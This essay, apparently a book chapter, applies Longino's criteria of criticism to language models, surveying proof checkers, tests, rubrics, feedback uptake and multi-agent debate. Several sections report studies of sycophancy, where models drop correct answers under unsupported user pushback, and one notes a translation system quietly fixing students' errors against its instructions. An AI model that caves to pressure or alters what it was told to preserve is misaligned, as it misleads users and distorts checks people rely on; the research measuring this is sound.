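A critic can object to anything in a piece of work, from a false claim to the choice of words. Longino's third condition is that there must be public standards for deciding which objections the author has to answer. For a language model's work, the standard could be, from the one that settles the most disputes to the one that settles the fewest, a proof checker, a set of program tests, retrieved sources, a written rubric or a general instruction such as "find problems".

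### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. To check a result, someone writes the theorem as Lean code, using definitions from a library, and then writes the proof. Lean compiles the code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. This settles almost any dispute about whether the steps are valid.

The kernel can't check whether the code states the theorem the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the code also covers a = b = c = 0, where the two sides are equal. The statement compiles even though it is false. No proof of it would compile, so this mistake would be discovered. But a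 mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed, and *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that people may then cite a trivial fact as a deep result.

The code may also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. For around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

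Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a translation into Lean compiles but has the wrong meaning. A GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 87.2 percent of the translations compiled, but two judges from different model families accepted only 57.7 percent of the 227. People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

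One of the wrong translations concerned a set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses and so must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity.

Lean's error messages helped the agent less than the compile rate suggests. They raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83 percent of their translations accepted on a single attempt without tools, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.2 itself.

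Translation can also hide the error that the checker should find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the system fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose, that kept the student's step from compiling. Its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

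### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls it AI-written.

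Eight days earlier, Xena had published four questions for judging such a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the proof came out.

1. Does the Lean statement match the ordinary one? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
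3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Answering the fourth question requires several checkers because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof, relying on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

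Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted a table of his checks of the Lean proof as they finished. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says he ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checks required no judgement, and anyone can download the files and repeat the checks with other software, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, Sutherland or Claude. If the checks had required judgement, it would matter that an Anthropic model had also helped to write the proof.

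Even here, a mathematician could object that a proof of this length doesn't help people understand why the hypothesis is true. That would be a fair criticism of the proof's value, but it wouldn't make the proof incorrect.

### Program tests

A program test settles whether code works for a chosen input by running it and comparing the result with the expected one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways that tests miss errors. They may never run the code that a patch affects, or they may run it and accept a result that is only superficially correct.

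In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 500 reported problems from real software projects. For each problem, they built a formal specification, which defines what the code must do for every permitted input. About a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still failed on some input. When the model received a correct specification, it solved 95.1 percent of the problems, compared with 85.0 percent without one.

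When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour. As with mathematics, the hard part was stating what people wanted.

Tests can also be too strict. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a program whose help text left out an option. A patch added the option to the printed text, as the bug report asked. It failed because the test also required a certain function to return the text instead of printing it, which is how the project's own fix worked.

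*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to find tests like this. Two model judges flag tests that seem to demand more than the task description does. The researchers then loosen the suspect requirement and regrade patches that had failed. Loosening any test will let more patches pass, so for comparison they do the same with tests that neither judge flagged.

### Whether feedback from tools helps

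Two methods from 2023 made tool feedback popular. In CRITIC, a model checks its answer with a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, writes a critique based on the results and revises the answer. In Self-Debugging, a model runs its program and uses the results to repair it. Enthusiasm has since cooled. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) cites a finding by Olausson and colleagues that self-repair helps less than people often assume once the extra computation it uses is counted.

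How much self-debugging helps a model depends heavily on who writes the tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports that programs improved significantly over several rounds when the model had reliable tests, but that self-debugging worked poorly even on basic problems when the model wrote its own.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured what running code adds for more capable models. They gave 200 software problems to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to Codex with GPT-5.2. In one condition, the agents could run code without limit. In another, the prompt told them not to run the project's tests, and the software those tests needed was missing. The restriction lowered the share of problems solved by 1.25 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

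The likely reason is that the agents' own checks rarely exposed their errors. Between 81 and 100 percent of the patches that failed the official tests had passed the checks the agent ran. An agent that misunderstands a bug report will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the test result is outside information only in a narrow sense. Some of these patches may have been correct and failed because the official tests were too strict, but probably not most of them.

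*ExecCritic* (2026) generates tests independently and keeps them fixed while the model repairs the code, so the model can't change the standard to suit its patch.

### Retrieved sources

To check a factual claim against a source, a critic has to find a suitable document, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. The program that looked up references at Agents4Science did only the first step, so it couldn't flag a citation to a real paper that didn't support the claim.

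Even a relevant passage may be wrong or out of date, and failing to find a source doesn't make a claim false. Two people can agree on what a passage says but disagree about whether it supports the claim, as in Longino's hormone example. Retrieved sources therefore settle disputes about dates, names and figures better than disputes about interpretation. It helps to agree beforehand on which sources count and how recent they must be.

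### Written rubrics

A rubric lists criteria, such as accuracy or coherence, and often describes several levels for each. A judge reads the work and chooses a level. This shows what a score is based on, but the judge still has to decide what words like "coherent" mean.

One way to test a rubric is to see whether different judges reach the same verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made this comparison with two kinds of judge. Three were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and the others were decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Each judge made 5,003 judgements, applying the same criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

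The main decision model, Jev, was often as accurate as the language models at a small fraction of the cost, but it also made the same mistakes. On all seven sets of texts with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these sets, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0 percent. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

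The second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had a similar pattern, with 86.5 percent of its confident errors repeated, compared with an expected 47.9 percent. Combining the verdicts of several judges didn't reliably beat using the most accurate judge alone.

The gap between judges and people was largest on essays by people learning English. The human raters gave one of the top two levels 36.3 percent of the time, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models did so more than 4.2 percent of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the criteria left out. On most of the sets, the models read a rewritten rubric, while the raters had each dataset's original instructions. (The Decider came much closer to the raters on these essays, and the study can't explain why.)

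The human ratings have problems too. On sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. On a set of answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the ratings about as often as any judge did. Those ratings may have measured something other than the intended criterion.

Agreement between judges therefore doesn't validate a rubric, because they may all have filled a gap in its wording the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same wording to untrained people, or adding sample essays for each level, to see whether the gap closes.

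### Instructions to "find problems"

A critic given an instruction such as "find problems" has to use its own definition of a problem. The author can't then cite the instruction to show that an objection is irrelevant.

The better the work, the larger the share of false objections. Suppose a share e of answers contain an error, the critic misses a share m of the flawed answers, and it wrongly rejects a share f of the sound ones. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of rejections that are justified:

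e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the critic misses 10 percent of flawed answers (m) and rejects 10 percent of sound ones (f). If 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed, it correctly rejects 270 and wrongly rejects 70, so 79 percent of its rejections are justified. If only 10 of the 1,000 are flawed, it correctly rejects 9 and wrongly rejects 99, and the share falls to 8 percent.

Something similar happened when GPT-5.2 reviewed Lean translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, but a later review by two stronger models found real errors in only four of them. It also gave two nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2. GPT-5.2 had a written rubric and only had to judge whether the meaning matched. An open-ended search for problems would probably produce more false objections.

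### When critics object to the standard

A standard limits which criticism the author has to answer, but the standard itself may be at fault. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, finds a conflict in Longino's account. It requires a community to respond to a criticism only if the criticism bears on achieving the community's goals, but it also requires the community to respond to criticism of the goals themselves by defending or revising them. A critic who rejects a goal isn't helping anyone achieve it, so the first requirement would let the community ignore every criticism of its goals.

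In Lari's example from economics, some feminist economists want the discipline to study everything people need to live well, including unpaid care and housework, and to use interviews and fieldwork more. Most economists see their discipline as a particular method, built on formal models of individual choice. The critics object to how narrow the models' task is, not to how well the models perform it. Lari found that mainstream economists had hardly responded to this criticism in three decades. They would be excused under the first principle but not the second.

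The solution is to separate two discussions. In the first, people take a goal as given and argue about whether a method or assumption serves it, so criticism has to be relevant to that goal. In the second, they argue about the goal itself, and it would be circular to demand that critics help achieve it. Their criticism is relevant if it appeals to a widely accepted purpose of science in general, such as useful knowledge or a better society.

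A critic who raises a relevant objection is owed a reply, but not agreement. Economists, for example, could reply that sociologists are better placed to do the fieldwork. Critics shouldn't keep repeating an objection after an adequate reply, and the work of replying shouldn't fall unfairly on a few people.

This removes the contradiction, but people who agree that science should improve human well-being may still mean different things by it. Lari acknowledges that this may be true of the two groups of economists, and calls the proposal a first pass at the problem.

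#### A rubric written by the model's developer

The same conflict arises when a company writes the rubric for its own model. Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot awards points for complete answers. A patients' group objects that long answers make the advice to see a doctor easy to miss. If the only goal is completeness, the developer can dismiss the objection as irrelevant, and the model keeps its high score.

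In Lari's terms, the objection belongs to the second discussion. It appeals to the purpose of a medical chatbot, which is to help people look after their health. The developer therefore owes the group an answer, which could be a change to the rubric or evidence that patients do notice the advice.

Lari's solution doesn't settle who should judge that answer. The developer is a poor choice because a change to the rubric could lower its model's score. Someone independent could decide, or the developer could at least publish the objection and its reply together. The rubric should also stay fixed during a review, so that neither side can change the rules after seeing the scores. If the rubric changes later, the old answers need to be rescored before anyone compares them with new answers.

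### Sorting ten objections

Suppose a public library asks a model to write a program that calculates late fees and a notice that explains them. The library charges 20 cents a day for each late item, up to $5 per item, and nothing for children's books. The notice has to give all these rules in at most 150 words. A critic raises ten objections.

| Objection | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program limits the fee to $5 per borrower. | Error | The limit is per item. Two books 30 days late should cost $10, and the program charges $5. |
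| 2. The notice doesn't mention that children's books are free. | Error | It has to give all the rules. |
| 3. The notice is 180 words long. | Error | The limit is 150. |
| 4. The program's variable names are too short. | Preference | The library has no rule about names, and the fees don't depend on them. |
| 5. "Overdue charge" sounds better than "late fee". | Preference | Both terms are accurate. |
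| 6. The notice should start with the $5 limit. | Preference | The rules can come in any order. |
| 7. The notice should open with a greeting. | Preference | The library didn't ask for one. |
| 8. It's unclear whether days when the library is closed count as late. | Objection to the standard | The fee rules allow either reading. |
| 9. A limit of 150 words leaves no room for a Spanish version. | Objection to the standard | The critic is disputing the limit itself. |
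| 10. Late fees keep poorer families from borrowing, so there should be none. | Objection to the standard | The critic is disputing the decision to charge fees. |

A test settles the first objection and a word count settles the third. If the test had shown a fee of $10, the first objection would still have been a claim about an error, but a false one. The model can ignore the four preferences. A preference can become an objection to the standard if the critic has a better reason for it, such as evidence that borrowers don't read notices without a greeting.

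The last three objections are for the library to answer. It has to decide how to treat closed days before anyone can say whether the program handles them correctly. The objection to late fees is relevant because the library exists to lend books, though the library might reply that fees bring books back for other readers. Unless the library changes its policy, a program that charged no fees would be wrong, even if the critic's argument against them is good.

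## Making correct criticism change the answer

A model may fail to fix an error that a critic has identified, or give up a right answer because a critic mistakenly objected. Good uptake of criticism, Longino's second condition, avoids both failures. Longino, quoted in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* (Eigi, 2015), says that a community's assumptions must "remain logically sensitive" to critical discussion. This excludes assumptions that never change as well as those that change whenever anyone complains.

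According to the philosopher Kristina Rolin (2017), in *Scientific Community*, an individual scientist responds appropriately to criticism by either revising the view or giving a counter-argument. For a model, this means revising its answer when an objection is correct and explaining why the objection is wrong when it is mistaken, so a test of uptake has to measure both.

### Errors that survive correct feedback

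Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal criticism to see how much of it they could use. When a solver model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained which step was wrong and how to proceed. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and long multiplication.

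Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the good feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percent below that level on competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude never solved some problems. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of its labels in a sample. On multiple-choice tests, solvers often kept choosing one or two options that the feedback had already rejected, which the blind guesser described earlier never does.

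The cause remains unknown. Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Confidence: solvers that were more confident in their first answers did not end up with noticeably different accuracy.
- Familiarity: the popularity of a subject on Wikipedia had no consistent relation to improvement.
- Length: problems that took more reasoning steps were hardly more resistant to correction.
- The questions themselves: different models got stuck on different ones.

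Making the solver's answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried helped more, but scores still fell short of the target.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures, because the category includes both solvers that ignored a comment and solvers that tried to follow it but couldn't. In one test, solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20 percent right, possibly because they lacked the skill. The experiment also retried only wrong answers, so it can't show how often the same solvers would have accepted bad advice.

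A model's own reasoning might also make it worse at using feedback. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested how well small models avoided social stereotypes and toxic language when given comments from a larger model. They conclude that the small models used the comments poorly, especially when the comments were combined with the models' own written reasoning.

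Their scores only weakly support this. Comments alone raised Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers to questions about age from 58.6 to 98.8 percent. The average toxicity of its text was 0.053 without any correction, 0.022 with comments alone, and 0.029 with comments and written reasoning. In the 11 stereotype categories, adding reasoning changed the score by less than one point.

### Right answers lost under pressure

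*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the opposite failure. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer without evidence. Across 67,640 conversations, ten models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to raise accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones. About 88 percent of its first answers were right, so it would have lost more right answers than it gained even if every change to a wrong answer had corrected it. The wording of the challenge also affected accuracy, which fell by an average of 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

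Newer models still give in to pushback, though some rarely do. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent when the user asserted something false. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presented a correct solution to an engineering problem and insisted that it was wrong. Proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time even on problems they had solved themselves. The rate was 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

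Models seem much more likely to give in to a wrong objection when the claim is hard to check. The eight models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) almost always held to well-established facts under pressure. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. The user's tactics made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0 percent of the time, and emotional appeals and fallacies slightly less often. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found larger differences between forms of pressure. If difficulty has the same effect in reviews, a model will be most likely to accept a mistaken objection when its user is also least able to check it.

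### Resisting pressure without losing corrections

Pressure that makes a model abandon a right answer can also lead it to fix a wrong one. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in small models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC, which covers school science. After each answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then give a short or full-length reply before choosing again.

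| Model and test | Reply limit in tokens | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
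| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

With longer replies, the Qwen models repaired far more answers, while their damage rates changed much less. OLMo's drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, but it fits the accuracy rule, because its repair and damage rates imply a limit of 74.2 percent, just below its initial accuracy.

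These gains don't show that the challenge was useful. It followed every answer, right or wrong, so it gave no information about which ones needed fixing. The first prompt was also weak because it left no room for written reasoning, so the longer reply was the models' first chance to work through the question. Still, a model needs room to check an objection before deciding whether to accept it. In the FlipFlop experiment, half of the replies to a challenge were no longer than 36 words.

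A model's polite agreement with criticism is a poor sign that it will change its answer. When OLMo gave full replies to MMLU questions, it opened 80 percent of them by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers.

Attempts to stop models from abandoning right answers often make them harder to correct when they are wrong. Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity in a test where the model answered without reasoning first. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, and accuracy stayed the same. A milder remedy, telling the model not to change an answer without a reason, had no measurable effect in a test with short replies.

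Training can have the same side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models dropped right answers under pressure without evidence, and how often they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. They then trained the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking test, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 32.9 points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected itself after seeing evidence by about 50 points. Training for both goals worked better, though each model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four tests.

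### What a useful objection contains

An objection can be more or less specific. If a library program limits late fees to $5 per borrower, when the library's limit is per item, a critic could say only that the program is wrong. The critic could also point to the line that applies the limit, or explain that the limit should be per item. Another option is to give a counterexample that the author can run, such as two books that are each 30 days late. The fee should be $10, but the program charges $5.

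Models fix more errors when feedback is more specific. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions, many about programming and mathematics, and then asked two models to improve the answers. The table shows how often the revision fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
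|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini fixed most of the errors without any feedback, so a test of whether a model uses criticism also needs to measure how many errors it fixes when asked only to improve its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, explanations helped more on the harder tests. After ten rounds with a full explanation each time, Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3 percent of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answers were right.

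Neither study tested counterexamples, but in principle they have two advantages. The author can run the counterexample instead of trusting the critic's argument, and a critic with a mistaken objection will have trouble finding one, because the program will give the right result in every case the critic tries.

Giving a reason can also make a mistaken objection more convincing. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a model. Performance fell by 34 percent when the suggestion came with a justification that another model had written while making the same mistake, and by 11 and 7 percent with the other two methods. Language models used as critics produce this kind of fluent justification.

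The apparent source of the evidence also affects whether a model uses it. Ma and colleagues introduced the same text either as a reference note or with the words "I think". All four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the text looked like the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell from 53.7 to 40.0 percent. A critic that has a document should therefore present the text as a quotation from it.

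#### Training a critic to write better objections

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained a critic called ToolRM for models that use outside programs. Such a model uses a program by writing a tool call, which names the program and the values to send it. ToolRM learned by choosing the better response in each of about 30,000 pairs. A program had scored the responses against correct tool calls.

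Li and colleagues then had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write tool calls and edit them after reading a critique. With ToolRM as the critic, accuracy was 11.4 points higher than with no critic. ToolRM's base model, before it was trained as a critic, already raised accuracy by 9.4 points, perhaps because it was a reasoning model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct was not. Training added only the other 2.0 points. Its clearer benefit was to shorten the critic's average output from 3,211 to 1,111 tokens.

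Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. On the same tasks, using ToolRM to choose among 16 fresh attempts raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, though the two experiments may not have started from the same score. Li and colleagues report overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many correct calls the edits made wrong.

### Testing with one valid and one invalid objection

A direct test of uptake uses the author model's own answers that contain a known error. Each answer gets one valid objection, which identifies the error, and one invalid objection, which disputes something correct. For the library program, the valid objection is that the limit should be per item. The invalid one could be that the program should charge for children's books because the fee applies to each late item, which sounds plausible but overlooks the exemption.

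The tester sends the two objections in separate copies of the conversation, so one can't influence the response to the other. For each answer, the model then accepts only the valid objection, both, neither or only the invalid one. Suppose four models each take the test with 100 answers.

| Model | Only valid | Both | Neither | Only invalid | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | All objections accepted |
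|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Model B revises most often, but it treats valid and invalid objections alike. It would score as highly as Model A on a test with only valid objections. Counting all revisions would make A look no better than Model C, which in effect accepts objections at random. Only A distinguishes valid objections from invalid ones, accepting the valid ones at a rate 80 percentage points higher. Each of the other three models accepts both kinds at the same rate.

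The difference matters more when many of the critic's objections are invalid. If 30 of 100 objections are valid, A and B each accept 27 of the valid ones, but A accepts only 7 of the 70 invalid ones while B accepts 63.

Some details affect whether the test is fair.

1. Make the two objections similar in length, tone and level of detail, and give a reason for both. Ma and colleagues paired right answers with bare pressure and wrong answers with evidence. A model could get a perfect score on that test by obeying every message that contained evidence.
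2. Take the invalid objections from a real critic's false alarms where possible, since invented ones may be too easy to reject.
3. Let the model reason at full length before it decides.
4. Count an objection as accepted only if the model changes the work. For valid objections, also record whether the change fixed the error and whether it broke anything else.
5. Check the result with a program or a person. Asking another model which version is better is unreliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with the help of feedback. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected version in just 54.6 percent of these cases.

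When a model rejects an objection, its reply should explain why, as Rolin's standard requires. The critic can then check the explanation. A model that keeps the exemption for children's books but can't cite the library's rule may have kept it by chance or because it tends not to change its answers.

### Corrections that last beyond the conversation

Even a model that does well on this test changes only one answer when it accepts an objection, so it falls short of the lasting change that Longino requires.

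Whether this rules out uptake depends on who has to learn. The philosopher Justin Biddle distinguished two readings of Longino's condition, which Eigi discusses. On one, most individual members must respond to criticism, while on the other, the community as a whole must respond, even if some members don't. A system that includes a model, its records and the people in charge could satisfy the second reading even if the model stays the same. The system could keep a correction in the model's memory, in an issue record or in new training.

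#### Memory

A memory system saves notes and adds them to later prompts. It uses few resources and takes effect immediately, but it keeps bad corrections as well as good ones. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* warns that a model that wrongly concedes a point can carry the concession into later steps of a task.

The closest evidence on whether saved corrections help comes from *Reflexion*, where notes from earlier attempts improved results on hard programming problems only when the model also had tests. The notes were used for repeated attempts at the same problem, so this result doesn't show whether a correction helps with a different problem weeks later. It seems prudent to save a correction only after someone has confirmed it, and to include the evidence for it and the conditions under which it applies.

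#### Issue records

An issue record doesn't change the model, but it can lead to a permanent check. If the library adds the case of the two late books to its program's tests, every later version must charge $10 to pass. The model may make the mistake again, but the test will catch it. This works only for errors that a test can detect. A misjudged tone or a weak argument would need a written rule, which the model has to follow.

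The evidence for issue records comes from individual cases. For example, Song found a mistake while reusing saved records, and an agent withdrew a paper after an editor's warning. Both cases show that a record can expose further errors, but neither measures whether the same kind of error became less common.

#### Retraining on critiques

Only training changes the model itself. It can alter how a model responds to challenges in general. Laban and colleagues trained a small model on artificial FlipFlop conversations and reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60 percent. Teaching a model the content of a particular objection is a different task. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefits of user feedback to carry over to training, but in their own experiments they only used feedback to revise answers.

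They also found an obstacle to such training. In real conversations, when only the revision made with feedback solved the user's problem, the judge preferred it in 34 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 percent for Qwen3-8B. A developer who used this judge to choose training examples would discard many of the real corrections. (The labels for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors, because a person checking them often disagreed with the automatic grader.)

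Training models to accept evidence can also make them too willing to change their answers. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on mathematical problems, the rate at which it corrected itself after seeing evidence rose by 15.0 points, but the rate at which it gave in to pressure without evidence rose by 11.7 points.

#### Checking whether a correction has lasted

A tester can compare all three methods in the same way. Some time after the correction, the tester opens a new conversation and gives the model the original task, a different task to which the correction also applies, and a similar task to which it doesn't. The tester also runs the same tasks without the memory, record or training as a baseline. For the late fees, the tester could ask for the original program again, then for one that handles late films under the same rules, and then for one for a library whose $5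 limit really is per borrower. A model that applies the limit per item in all three has kept the correction but not the reason for it.

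## Deciding how much weight each critic gets

When several models review the same work, they often disagree, so their verdicts need to be combined by some rule. If every critic counts equally, two weak critics can overrule a strong one, but if only the strongest counts, the others' correct objections are ignored. Longino's condition of tempered equality lets authority vary with competence but not for arbitrary reasons. The number of copies is one arbitrary source of influence, since anyone can run one model many times and outvote a different model that runs once.

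### Debate compared with a majority vote

In multi-agent debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

Huang and colleagues tested a well-known version of this method with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. They compared it with a majority vote over the same number of separate answers.

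| Responses | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

Adding two rounds of debate to three initial answers raised accuracy by half a point, while adding six more separate answers raised it by 5.7 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is mostly another way to find the answer that several attempts agree on, with the models tallying the answers themselves.

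Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made a similar comparison on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday knowledge. Five copies of a small model debated for two, three or five rounds. In one version, every copy received all the others' answers. In another, each copy received only some of them, and in a third, a central copy combined them. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

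| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate where all see all, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate where all see all, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

None of the nine combinations of debate version and length matched the vote's average with either model, although two rounds of debate use three times as many responses as the vote. With Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the two mathematical tests. On plain arithmetic, for example, the vote scored 99 percent and two rounds of open debate scored 76 percent. On the five non-mathematical tests, the same debate averaged 70.3 percent, slightly above the vote's 69.1.

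### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the probability that the agent will give it. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it saw.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then sees one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer gives the right answer, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer gives the wrong one, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected new belief is

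0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The same thing happens in every later round. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning the expected next value always equals the current one. A particular debate may move towards or away from the right answer, but debates on average do neither.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the average agent because the agents' separate errors partly cancel out. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If a debate brings all five to the same answer without making them more accurate on average, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Debate can therefore make a vote less accurate even when it doesn't lower the agents' average accuracy.

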